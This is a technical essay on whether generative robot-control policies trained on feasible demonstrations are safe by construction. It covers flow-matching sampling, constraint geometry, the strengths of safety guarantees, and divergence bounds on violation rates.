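# Does restricting a learned policy to feasible actions make a system safe by construction?

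## How learned policies generate actions, and what a safety guarantee is

A learned policy is a trained model that takes in camera images and joint readings and outputs motor commands for a robot. Many recent policies are generative and belong to the same family of models as image generators. They produce a command by drawing a random sample from a probability distribution fitted to recordings of people operating the robot. Every recording shows a motion that a real arm made, so the samples tend to be motions that an arm can make. A robot is "safe by construction" if its design rules out harmful commands, so that nobody has to check them one by one. Whether sampling feasible motions makes a robot safe in this sense depends on how the sampling works and on what a safety guarantee has to contain.

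### A robot arm, a cup and a glass

For example, a robot arm might have to carry a cup across a table, past a wine glass. The *state* is everything physically relevant at a given moment, including the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the cup and the glass. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. An *action* is one command, such as a target angle for each joint. The policy has no direct access to the state and instead receives an *observation*, which might consist of camera images, joint-sensor readings and a written instruction. If the cup hides the glass from the camera, the observation doesn't include the glass, even though it is part of the state.

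Most current systems generate a short sequence of actions at once, called an *action chunk*. *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (Foland, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot with two seven-joint arms, each with a gripper, so a single action is a list of 16 numbers. The policy takes in the last two observations and predicts the next 16 actions, and the control system executes the first eight before it queries the policy again. Each sample from the policy is therefore 256 numbers, and the arms carry out half of them before a new image can affect their motion. Computing a chunk also takes time, and in the scheme that *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes, the robot keeps running the previous chunk while it computes the next. If somebody nudges the glass during that interval, the arm moves for a while as though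 the glass hadn't moved.

The usual way to train such a policy is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning from demonstrations. *Deep Generative Models in Robotics*, a survey by Urain, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), describes this as density estimation, which means fitting the model so that its distribution of actions, given an observation and a goal, is as close as possible to the distribution behind the demonstrations. The survey also notes that training pushes the model to resemble the data, while users judge the robot by whether it completes the task. Training to resemble the data does not directly optimise for safety either.

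A generative policy fits a whole distribution of actions, even though the arm needs only one. The textbook reason is that demonstrators differ. If half of them carry the cup to the left of the glass and half to the right, a policy trained by ordinary regression learns the average route, which goes through the glass. A generative policy can represent both routes and pick one. This ability may matter less in practice. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled repeatedly from trained policies in situations chosen for their ambiguity and found single clusters of actions, not separate routes. On three tasks, replacing a random sample with the mean of 64 samples lowered the success rate by only two to four percentage points.

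### Training and sampling a flow-matching policy

Flow matching is a common way to train generative policies, including vision-language-action models (VLAs), the large policies that turn images and a written instruction into robot actions. In the form Pan and colleagues use, one training step goes as follows.

Take a recorded observation $o$ and the action chunk $a$ that the demonstrator executed. Draw a list $z$ of random numbers of the same length from a standard Gaussian distribution, and draw a time $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Then mix the two:

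$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the demonstrated chunk. In between it travels along a straight line with constant velocity $a - z$. A neural network $b_\theta$ receives the mixture, the time and the observation, and has to predict that velocity without access to $a$ or $z$. The loss is the average squared error over recordings, noise draws and times:

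$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| b_\theta(I_t, t, o) - (a - z) \big\|^2$$

Many combinations of noise and demonstration can produce the same mixture, so the network minimizes squared error by outputting the mean of their velocities. If the data held only one chunk $a$ for some observation, the ideal output at a point $x$ would be $(a-x)/(1-t)$, the velocity that covers the remaining distance to $a$ in the remaining time. With thousands of demonstrations, the network learns a weighted average of these velocities.

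To generate an action, the system draws fresh noise $z$, sets $a_0 = z$ and follows the learned velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}a_t}{\mathrm{d}t} = b_\theta(a_t, t, o)$$

The endpoint $a_1$ is the chunk that the arm executes. A computer approximates the path in a few discrete steps, each time adding the step length multiplied by the predicted velocity. Pan and colleagues use nine steps. The noise is the only source of randomness, so the same noise and observation always yield the same chunk.

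*Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) uses the opposite time convention, with noise at 1 and the action at 0. It also notes that many VLAs sample training times unevenly, which leaves fewer training examples in the nearly noise-free region where the last small corrections happen.

Flow matching is related to the older diffusion policy, which learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to the demonstrations. Flow matching instead learns the velocity from noise to action directly. According to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), this often allows straighter paths and fewer steps.

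The glass enters these equations only through the observation. Neither the loss nor the sampling equation contains a term for the distance between the cup and the glass. If the policy avoids the glass, it does so because the demonstrators avoided it and training draws the policy's samples towards their actions.

### Constraints with volume and constraints without

Suppose the operator writes down a rule that the cup must stay at least 5 cm from the glass. The actions that satisfy all the written rules form the *permitted set*. Its shape matters a lot for a method that works by approximation.

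The 5 cm rule is an *inequality constraint*, $d(q) \ge 5$ cm, where $d(q)$ is the distance between the cup and the glass when the joints are at angles $q$. If the cup is 8 cm from the glass, any small enough change to the joint angles still satisfies the rule. The set of permitted joint angles has volume, so a slightly inaccurate policy can stay inside it by keeping away from the edge.

In Foland and colleagues' task, two arms lift a box onto a shelf. The grippers must keep a fixed position and orientation relative to each other, or the arms will drop the box or pull it apart. This is an *equality constraint*. Relative position and orientation take three numbers each, so the constraint is six equations on the arms' fourteen joint angles. In general, $k$ independent equations $h(q)=0$ on $n$ joint angles leave a smooth surface of dimension $n-k$ (Kyaw, Cohn and colleagues, 2026, *Induced Riemannian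 Metrics for Motion Planning with Constraints*). Here the surface has dimension eight in a fourteen-dimensional space, so it has no volume, and a randomly chosen configuration will almost surely miss it. Obstacles then rule out parts of the surface.

Such a surface is a *manifold*, a set that looks like flat space when one zooms in far enough, as the Earth's surface looks flat from a garden. A network that outputs fourteen angles with even a tiny error will generally land off the surface, so people who say that a policy "satisfies" an equality constraint mean that it does so within some tolerance. Foland and colleagues used special control software to keep their demonstrations on the surface, and counted errors in them below $10^{-10}$ metres and $10^{-6}$ radians as no violation. Motion planners also treat the two kinds of constraint differently. *RMRRT* (2026) describes some planners that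 move directly along the equality surface and others that add penalties to discourage motion towards an inequality boundary.

Researchers working on generative models use "manifold" more loosely. Their "action manifold" is a hypothetical surface, with no known equation, near which valid action sequences are supposed to lie.

### What a guarantee consists of

A safety guarantee has a condition, assumptions under which it holds, and a strength, so the statement "the robot is safe" is not yet a guarantee.

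*RAIL* (2024), a method for running imitation-learned policies under hard constraints, states the first two explicitly. Its condition is that the space occupied by the robot never overlaps an obstacle at any instant of continuous time. The condition covers continuous time because a controller fills in commands between the ones that the policy predicts, and as Foland and colleagues observe, these intermediate commands can break a constraint that all the predicted ones satisfy. The main assumption is full observability, meaning that the safety check has the true state of the robot and the true positions and physical properties of the objects. If a glass is hidden behind the cup, this assumption fails, and the theorem, though still true, does not apply.

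The strongest guarantee is that the condition always holds. For a system with random elements, the nearest equivalent is that it holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a separate and stricter problem than limiting the average violation. A weaker guarantee sets a minimum probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a version in which the robot stays inside a safe set for the entire run with probability at least $1-\delta$, for some small chosen $\delta$. A limit on the average, or expected, amount of violation is weaker still.

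Two policies can have the same average number of violations per run but very different probabilities of committing any violation. Suppose a run lasts 100 time steps, and let $C$ be the number of steps during which the cup is closer than 5 cm to the glass. The requirement that $C$ average at most 1 allows a policy that lets the cup come too close for one step in every run, which breaks the 5 cm rule in 100% of runs. It also allows a policy that breaks the rule in only 1% of runs but keeps the cup pressed against the glass for all 100 steps of those runs.

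A low enough average of $C$ guarantees a low probability of violation. Since $C$ is a whole number, the chance of any violation is at most the average of $C$ (Markov's inequality), so an average of 0.01 caps the violation rate at 1%. A low violation rate does not guarantee a similarly low average, since the second policy has a violation rate of 1% and an average of 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point in general terms, that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply the probabilistic constraint without being equivalent to it. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) raises the further objection that the average is also taken over starting positions, so it gives no safety probability for the particular position where a run begins.

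The weakest level is the soft constraint, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes as constraint satisfaction that the system only encourages, for example through a penalty during training. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal proof, statistical bounds and empirical results. It notes that proofs and bounds hold only under their stated assumptions, and that good benchmark scores give no assurance about rare cases. A thousand runs past the glass without incident are useful evidence, but not a guarantee in any of the senses above.

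### Where "by construction" comes from

The idea began in programming. Edsger Dijkstra's *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968) proposed deriving a program from its specification, when the usual approach was to prove that a finished program met its specification. In his example, one process puts items into a buffer and another takes them out, and the second must never take from an empty buffer. Let $n$ be the number of items. The requirement $n \ge 0$ holds at the start, and only removing an item when $n = 0$ can break it. The programmer therefore allows removal only when $n \ge 1$, so the requirement always holds, whatever the relative speed of the two processes. In *A preliminary investigation into Computer Assisted Programming*, Dijkstra described the aim as "to prevent bugs from entering the construction".

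Computer scientists have since developed formal rules for this. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the programmer starts with a precondition, a postcondition and a placeholder for the code between them, then fills in the code step by step. Each permitted step has a side condition that somebody has to prove. Once no placeholders remain, the program is correct relative to its specification.

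Some people use the phrase less strictly. Anthony Hall's *Correctness by Construction* presents an industrial process that achieves fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code. That rate is very good, but a program of 100,000 lines could still contain several defects. When safety engineers on a mailing list defined "Correctness by Construction", their answers ranged from total correctness to "90% fewer defects".

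Control engineers adopted the stricter sense. Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar (2010), in *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, wanted to reduce the need for verification by generating the controller automatically from a specification and a mathematical model of the physical system. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, treat "correct-by-construction" as another name for this kind of synthesis. One method uses a control-invariant set, a set of states in which the system can always be kept by some available action. For the cup, it would contain the combinations of position and speed from which the arm can still stop short of the 5 cm line. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) applies the term "safety by construction" to such sets. Control barrier functions enforce a similar condition by limiting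 how fast the system may approach the boundary. This follows Dijkstra's logic of finding a property that holds at the start and allowing only the moves that preserve it.

Machine safety has a related idea that concerns a machine's design rather than a policy's actions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general international standard for machine design, defines an inherently safe design measure as one that eliminates hazards or reduces their risks by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices. For example, a designer could use a motor too weak to injure anybody instead of putting a fence around a strong one. An earlier edition, ISO (2003), explains that designers should try such measures first because they are likely to stay effective, while even well-designed safeguards may fail or people may defeat them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU)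 2023/1230* (2023) requires manufacturers to follow the same order. They must eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures, and then inform users about the remaining risks.

The machine-safety standard measures success by harm, which it defines as physical injury or damage to health. Property damage is excluded, so a broken wine glass counts only if the shards can cut someone. Correctness by construction means satisfying a written specification, so an arm proven to follow the 5 cm rule can still pour hot coffee over a hand if the specification has no rule about hands.

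## The argument for safety by construction

The argument that a generative policy is safe by construction starts from the *feasible set*, the actions that are physically possible in a given state. A feasible action keeps the joints within their limits, is consistent with the arm's dynamics and does not pass through solid objects. The argument has four premises:

1. Every action chunk that the model samples lies in the feasible set.
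2. Feasible actions are harmless.
3. Harmless single actions add up to a harmless run.
4. Premises 1 to 3 remain true in deployment.

If all four are true, the robot never causes harm and nobody needs to check its commands. This argument is a reconstruction. Parts of it appear in robotics papers, but no known paper states it in full, and the closest ones claim much less.

In the cup example, premise 1 means that the policy never commands a motion that the arm cannot make. Premise 2 looks doubtful, because the arm can easily knock over a wine glass with a feasible motion. A more charitable version replaces "feasible" with "demonstrated". If the operators only ever recorded harmless motions, a policy that reproduces those motions should be harmless too. The argument needs premise 3 because the arm could build up speed over a series of harmless moves until it can no longer stop before hitting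 the glass. It needs premise 4 because the robot may end up in a kitchen that looks nothing like the one in the recordings.

### The action manifold hypothesis

Premise 1 gets most of its support from the *action manifold hypothesis*. *ABot-M0* (2026), which describes a VLA trained on more than six million recorded trajectories, proposes under that name that effective robot actions lie on "a low-dimensional, smooth manifold governed by physical laws and task constraints". That is, most lists of numbers a policy could output as actions would make an arm jitter or jump, and the useful ones occupy a small part of the space.

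Other papers word the hypothesis differently, in ways that matter for safety. *Learning Action Manifold with Multi-view Latent Priors for Robotic Manipulation* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to "successful" actions. *PRIME W0* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to "feasible" action sequences and adds contact dynamics to the factors that shape the manifold. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) is the most cautious, claiming only that the demonstrations recorded under a given observation concentrate around structured patterns. None of these versions mentions harm, and although success is a stricter condition than feasibility, even a successful action can hurt somebody.

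There is good evidence for the low-dimensional part of the argument. *UniVEP* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many directions the variation within a task effectively uses, based on 2,000 demonstrated chunks from 50 simulated two-arm tasks. Each chunk is a list of 448 numbers. The measure, called the participation ratio, is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and $n$ if it spreads evenly over $n$ directions. It averaged 2.47 for the demonstrations and 35.81 for random noise. With only 40 chunks per task, the measure cannot exceed 39, so the true gap is probably wider. But a low ratio shows only that the demonstrations resemble one another, whether or not they are harmless. For example, forty recordings of an arm sweeping glasses off a table would also score low.

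### Predicting the clean action

These authors care about the hypothesis mainly because of what it implies for training. The flow-matching network described earlier predicts a velocity, $a - z$, which contains the random noise $z$. *ABot-M0* has the network predict the clean chunk $a$ instead. The sampler can then recover the velocity from the predicted chunk $\hat a$ and the current mixture $I_t$:

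$$\hat v = \frac{\hat a - I_t}{1-t}$$

*ABot-M0* computes the training loss on this recovered velocity, which multiplies the squared error in the action by $1/(1-t)^2$. At $t = 0.9$ the factor is 100, so even small errors late in sampling add a lot to the loss. Wang and colleagues leave out the factor and train on the error in the action itself. They also skip the step-by-step integration and execute the chunk the network first predicts from pure noise. Peng and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to predicting clean actions, although their written loss trains the network to predict velocity.

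The idea comes from image generation. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, point out that noise fills every dimension of the space, so a network must preserve all of the noise to predict noise or velocity, but can discard it to predict the clean image. They embedded two-dimensional data in spaces of up to 512 dimensions and trained a small network with hidden layers 256 units wide. At 512 dimensions, only the version that predicted clean data gave reasonable samples. This argument about network capacity gives a reason to expect a limited network to learn more easily when it predicts clean data, but it doesn't establish which outputs the network can never produce.

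Even the learning advantage of predicting the clean action depends on the model. Liang and colleagues trained policies that differed only in what the network predicted and in the loss. On StarVLA, a vision-language-action model, clean-action prediction with a velocity-weighted loss succeeded in 55.56% of runs and velocity prediction in 35.92%, with one network evaluation per chunk. On FastWAM, which starts from components pretrained to predict velocity, velocity prediction succeeded in 73.24% of runs and clean-action prediction in 34.20%, with ten evaluations. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (2026) cites evidence that the better target for image models also depends strongly on the architecture.

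*ABot-M0* comes closest to stating premise 1 when it says that its method shifts learning "from denoising to projection onto feasible manifolds". A projection in the mathematical sense returns the nearest point of the manifold, so its output is always on the manifold. The last layer of a network, however, can output any list of numbers, and training only makes some lists more likely than others. Liang and colleagues added a trace of noise to recorded actions and tested whether networks trained on the plain action error, the loss that Wang and colleagues use, could recover the originals. A nearest-point projection would have barely moved these inputs. In all six settings, the network's output was further from the recorded action than the noisy input had been, and in the worst case the squared error was 52.1 times as large. *ABot-M0*'s weighting of late errors may reduce this problem, but it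 is still a penalty on errors and does not confine the output to the manifold.

### What the papers claim

The abstracts of these four action-manifold papers do not mention safety. *ABot-M0* lists "decoding speed and policy stability" as the benefits of predicting actions directly. Xiao and colleagues report a higher success rate and more robustness to disturbances. Peng and colleagues report average success rates of 99.1% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 78.1% on their own real-robot tasks. They describe policies that are "physically legitimate" in their conclusion, which is at most a claim about feasibility.

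Wang and colleagues use "by construction" to describe a computational property, namely that their network produces a chunk without iterative denoising. On a real two-armed robot, the network completed 76 of 108 standard trials and took 24.2 milliseconds per chunk. Their five metrics are task success, generation time and three measures of how smooth and efficient the motion is. A pick-and-place trial counts as a success if the object ends up stably placed, regardless of whether the arm hit anything on the way.

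Papers that promise safety or constraint satisfaction add something to the generative model. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) considers a robot that has to open a drawer with a wine glass beside it, when no demonstration contained a glass. The method takes a constraint at deployment, as a set of allowed actions, then draws an action from the policy and finds the nearest allowed one. The paper calls this corrected action "safe by construction", but does not apply the term to the policy's own samples. In the paper's illustration, the most likely sample goes straight through the obstacle.

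*SAD-Flower* (2025) offers "formal guarantees for constraint satisfaction" and gets them by adding a control term $u_t$ to the learned velocity:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}a_t}{\mathrm{d}t} = b_\theta(a_t, t, o) + u_t$$

Setting $u_t = 0$ recovers ordinary flow matching and removes the guarantee. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) concludes that its method "can guarantee constraint satisfaction" because an operator rescales the policy's actions to fit within the limits. *PolyFlow* (2026) aims for "strict constraint satisfaction" by building the constraint, a region with flat faces, into the flow model. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) has no formula for the constraint, so it learns from yes-or-no answers about feasibility. It also attaches a separate "differentiable safeguard" to the policy. Other designs let the policy move only along a constraint surface, or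 mask out forbidden actions.

The extra parts in these methods suggest that their designers did not think training on feasible actions was enough. The methods' guarantees are also narrower than the four-premise argument's conclusion, since they cover a stated constraint and not harm in general.

### Diffusion sampling as projection

The best theoretical case for premise 1 is that diffusion sampling does behave like projection, approximately and under assumptions. Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, work this out. Let $K$ be the data manifold, $x$ a noisy point in $n$ dimensions and $\hat a(x)$ the network's estimate of the clean point behind it. They assume that

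$$\|\hat a(x) - \mathrm{proj}_K(x)\| \le \eta \,\mathrm{dist}_K(x), \qquad 0 \le \eta < 1$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_K(x)$ is the nearest point of $K$ and $\mathrm{dist}_K(x)$ the distance to it. With $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate misses the nearest point by at most a tenth of the distance that $x$ had to travel. The bound only has to hold when the noise level $\sigma$ matches the distance, roughly $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma \approx \mathrm{dist}_K(x)$.

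For small noise, the assumption follows from geometry. If $K$ has dimension $d$, much smaller than $n$, then almost all of a random perturbation is perpendicular to the surface. The nearest point of $K$ is therefore close to the original clean point, and a network that has learned to remove the noise has approximately learned to project onto $K$. The gap between these two points is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the distance from $x$ to $K$. For a chunk of 448 numbers near a three-dimensional surface, $\sqrt{3/448}$ is about 0.08. For very large noise, $x$ is so far from all the data that any weighted average of the data approximates the projection with an error that is small relative to that distance.

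Sampling then moves the point towards $K$ in repeated steps. In the deterministic sampler that Permenter and Yuan analyse, lowering the noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ moves the point a fraction $\beta = 1 - \sigma'/\sigma$ of the way to the network's estimate. If the estimate is exact, halving the noise halves the distance to $K$; if $\eta = 0.1$, halving the noise leaves at most 55% of the distance. The distance shrinks at every step as long as the noise falls slowly enough for the bound to keep applying.

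*Learning the Projection onto the Data Support* (2026) gives a related result for the score, the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. At low noise, the dominant part of the score points to the nearest point of the manifold. This seems to be the right explanation for why samples from these models look so much like valid data. If the demonstrators were careful, it also lends some support to the charitable version of premise 2.

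It falls short of a guarantee because the bound on the trained network's error is assumed, and Permenter and Yuan checked that assumption on image datasets, not on robot actions. The distance to $K$ also shrinks without reaching exactly zero, which matters for constraints whose feasible set has no volume, such as the fixed grip on a box. How closely trained robot policies keep to such a set is an empirical question.

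The number of demonstrations is also finite. *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support* notes that, at very low noise, accurate scores computed from finitely many samples point towards individual training examples. A policy that fitted its data perfectly would therefore replay recorded chunks. Those chunks were feasible in their original scenes, but any adaptation to a new scene has to come from how the network interpolates between recordings, which the theorem does not cover.

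Finally, the ideal estimate is an average of data points, so it lies in their *convex hull* (the set of all such averages) but not necessarily in $K$. When the input is pure noise, it gives no information about which route to take, so the ideal estimate is the mean of all the demonstrated routes. This is the same average that sends ordinary regression through the glass. A sampler with many steps can still settle on one side as the noise falls. The method of Wang and colleagues has only one step, so in a situation like this its ideal output would be the mean.

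### Staying close to the data

Offline reinforcement learning also gives a practical reason to keep a policy near its data. In that setting, the system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out new actions. It trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and then looks for actions with high estimates. For actions unlike any in the data, the estimates are extrapolations and may be wildly wrong, so the search is liable to pick actions whose reward the critic overestimates.

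Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, deal with this by making the policy a diffusion model and training it partly to imitate the dataset. They say that this implicitly keeps the policy on the data manifold, which is about as direct an appeal to premise 1 as the literature contains. In the same paper they call safety "a crucial aspect that these models do not inherently address". Their method, Safe Diffusion Q-learning, therefore minimises a loss with three parts:

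$$L = L_{\text{imitate}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; Q_c - \kappa)\big]$$

The imitation term discourages unfamiliar actions, and the second term rewards actions with a high expected reward $Q_r$. The third term penalises any action whose predicted future cost $Q_c$ exceeds a limit $\kappa$. Two critics estimate this cost, and the method uses the higher estimate to avoid underestimating danger. The penalty targets familiar but unsafe actions, which imitation alone would reproduce.

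Safe Diffusion Q-learning kept its average cost below the limit on all 12 simulated tasks in the tests. Ordinary behavioural cloning on the full dataset exceeded the limit on nine of them. The dataset contained plenty of unsafe behaviour, which cloning copied. On a task called BallCircle, cloning's cost was 31 times the limit, compared with 0.06 times for Safe Diffusion Q-learning, with almost the same reward. Cloning only the safe trajectories did much better but still exceeded the limit on two tasks, so safe demonstrations did not reliably produce a safe policy. The results table omits the diffusion policy without the penalty, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the penalty and how much from the better model.

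Kushwaha and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the policy that minimises the loss has an expected cost of at most $\kappa$ plus some slack. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks part of the slack, but the part due to the cost critic's error remains. The constraint is soft and limits only the average cost.

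## The difference between a likely action and a permitted one

Samples concentrate near the demonstrations, which is a fact about probabilities, but Premise 1 of the argument treats it as a fact about a set. An action is *plausible* if the trained policy gives it high probability density, and *permitted* if it belongs to the permitted set $C$. Plausibility varies by degree and comes from the training data, whereas an action is either in $C$ or not, and an operator can write down $C$ without seeing the data. The mathematics below would be the same if $C$ were the feasible set.

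All four combinations can occur. Take a policy trained to carry a cup to a coaster, and the rule that the cup must stay 5 cm from any glass:

- Plausible and permitted: the arm carries the cup around the glass at a distance of 10 cm, as the demonstrators did.
- Plausible but forbidden: somebody has put a second glass on the usual route, and the arm takes the usual route.
- Permitted but implausible: the arm jerks the cup towards the ceiling, far from the glass and also far from the coaster.
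- Neither: the arm swings the cup sideways into the glass.

People tend to overlook permitted but implausible cases because a system that only counts violations scores them as successes. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, found such cases in generated tables of scientific and commercial data. In a taxi record, for example, the drop-off must come after the pick-up. A standard method enforces such rules by moving any offending value to the nearest valid one. When the gap between two quantities was tiny compared with the quantities themselves, this method moved nearly every generated record to the boundary, which for taxis would mean trips that end almost as soon as they begin. All the records were valid and the usual quality measures looked fine, but the distribution of the gap was almost completely wrong.

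Changing how an action is described can also change its density, but not whether it belongs to the permitted set. Suppose a policy chooses a gripper opening $x$ between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. An opening of 0.9 has nine times the density of an opening of 0.1. If the engineers record $u = x^2$ instead, every opening has density 1. The rule "$x$ at most 0.5" becomes "$u$ at most 0.25" and permits exactly the same openings. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that under weak assumptions a suitable change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform. They also point out that in many dimensions the point of highest density can be far from almost all samples. For a standard Gaussian over 448 numbers, the length of the chunks discussed earlier, the density peaks at zero, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{448} \approx 21$ away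 from it.

### The policy restricted to the permitted set

An ideal sampler would produce actions that are both plausible and permitted. Let $q(a \mid o)$ be the policy's density for a chunk $a$ given the observation $o$ (here $q$ is a distribution, not a list of joint angles). The ideal target removes everything outside $C$ and rescales what is left:

$$q_C(a \mid o) = \frac{q(a \mid o)\,\mathbf{1}_C(a)}{Z(o)}, \qquad Z(o) = \int_C q(a \mid o)\,\mathrm{d}a$$

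The indicator $\mathbf{1}_C(a)$ is 1 for permitted chunks and 0 for the rest, and $Z$ is the probability that a sample from the policy is permitted. The target is undefined if $Z$ is zero. If the policy takes three routes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a new glass blocks the most common one, then $Z = 0.5$ and the other two have probabilities of 60% and 40% under the target. Rejection sampling, which redraws until a chunk is permitted, samples from this target exactly. It needs $1/Z$ draws on average, which is two in this example but 1,000 if $Z$ is 0.001.

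The target is also the distribution inside $C$ that changes the policy least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(r\|q) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim r}[\log (r(a)/q(a))]$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to the actions $r$ produces. Restricting the policy to $C$ gives a divergence of exactly $-\log Z$, which is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when half the samples are permitted.

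Published methods often treat staying close to a distribution and staying inside a set as separate requirements. *Constrained Generative Modeling with Manually Bridged Diffusion Models* (2025) fits a model as closely as possible to data that never break the constraint, and also requires the model to assign probability 1 to the permitted set. That requirement would be redundant if the model could match the data exactly. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, 2026) uses a barrier method to enforce the set during sampling while keeping each step's contribution to the divergence small. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) also seeks the closest distribution, but its formulation requires the constraint to hold only on average.

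*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction to whole runs, keeping only those in which the robot completes its task safely. In the simplest version of the paper's formula, the weight of each possible next chunk is its probability under the policy multiplied by the chance that the policy will go on to finish safely. If the policy picks chunk A 70% of the time and B 30%, but finishes safely 10% of the time after A and 90% after B, the weights are 0.07 and 0.27. The restricted policy therefore picks B 79% of the time. The paper uses the term "feasibility-likelihood gap" for cases like this, where the policy prefers the action with the lower chance of safe completion.

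### What a small divergence guarantees

Staying close to the data gives a policy some protection. Let $p$ be the distribution of demonstrated chunks in a given situation, and suppose the demonstrators never broke the rule, so $p(C) = 1$. Let $v$ be the policy's violation rate, the probability that a sampled chunk falls outside $C$.

Now sort all chunks into two bins, permitted and forbidden. Sorting discards information, and by a standard result (the data-processing inequality) it cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. The demonstrations fill the bins with probabilities 1 and 0, and the policy fills them with $1-v$ and $v$. Therefore

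$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \;\ge\; 1\cdot\log\frac{1}{1-v} + 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same two-bin reduction to compare language models by how often they solve a mathematics problem.

A divergence of 0.02 nats caps the violation rate at 1.98%. The divergence alone can't give a tighter bound, because a policy that reproduces the demonstrations 98% of the time and hits the glass the other 2% has a divergence of $-\log 0.98$, or about 0.0202 nats, and exactly reaches the cap for that divergence. Lowering the cap to one chunk in a million requires a divergence of about a millionth of a nat.

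The cap also hides differences between situations. If the divergence is 2 nats in one scene out of 100 and zero in the rest, the average is only 0.02 nats, but the violation rate in that one scene can be as high as 86%. The derivation also assumes that the demonstrations satisfy the rule in the situation at hand, and they may not once an operator adds a glass that the demonstrators never saw.

Even for a rule that the demonstrators always kept, it is hard to find out what the divergence is. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *On Flow Matching KL Divergence*, prove that if the learned velocity has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, then

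$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \le A_1\varepsilon + A_2\varepsilon^2$$

The theorem links the quality of training to the violation rate through $\varepsilon^2$, the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. Engineers see the loss during training but not $\varepsilon^2$, because the minimum is unknown. The minimum is positive because even a perfect network can only predict the mean of many possible velocities. The constants $A_1$ and $A_2$ also contain an exponential factor that grows with how sharply the velocities and densities vary. If the exponent is 10, the factor is about 22,000.

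The theorem requires smooth densities and velocity fields. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because *Flow Matching for Scalable Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) shows that a small velocity error doesn't in general bound the divergence, even when the velocity fields have a limited rate of change. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) explains that a model trained only on compliant data may still break the constraint in practice because the network has limited capacity and the data are finite. Removing noncompliant examples makes the dataset even smaller.

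### Thin sets

The bound fails when the demonstrations lie on a surface without volume, as with the fixed grip on a box. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) explains that the KL divergence is infinite when the data lie on such a surface and the model spreads its probability over the full space. The cap is then $1 - e^{-\infty} = 1$, which allows a violation every time. This is a problem for the argument for safety by construction, because if the action manifold hypothesis is literally true and the demonstrations lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, the bound gives no protection for a policy that has a density.

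Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues recommend measuring closeness by distance instead. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other under the most efficient plan. It stays finite for data on a surface, but it doesn't bound the violation rate for a thin set.

Suppose two grippers must stay 200 mm apart, with a tolerance of 0.5 mm, and the demonstrators kept them at exactly 200 mm. A policy reproduces the demonstrations perfectly except that it always places one gripper 1 mm too far out. The Wasserstein distance between the policy's actions and the demonstrated ones is 1 mm, which is tiny compared with the reach of an arm, yet every action violates the tolerance. A shift of 0.4 mm would have kept every action within it.

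The Wasserstein distance does bound the violation rate when demonstrators keep a margin from forbidden actions, such as staying 8 cm away under the 5 cm rule. Suppose every demonstrated action is at least $m$ from the nearest forbidden one, and the Wasserstein distance is $w$. Probability must move at least $m$ to reach a forbidden action, so the violation rate is at most $w/m$. If $w$ = 1 mm, this bound is 3.3% for $m$ = 30 mm, but 200% for $m$ = 0.5 mm, which rules out nothing.

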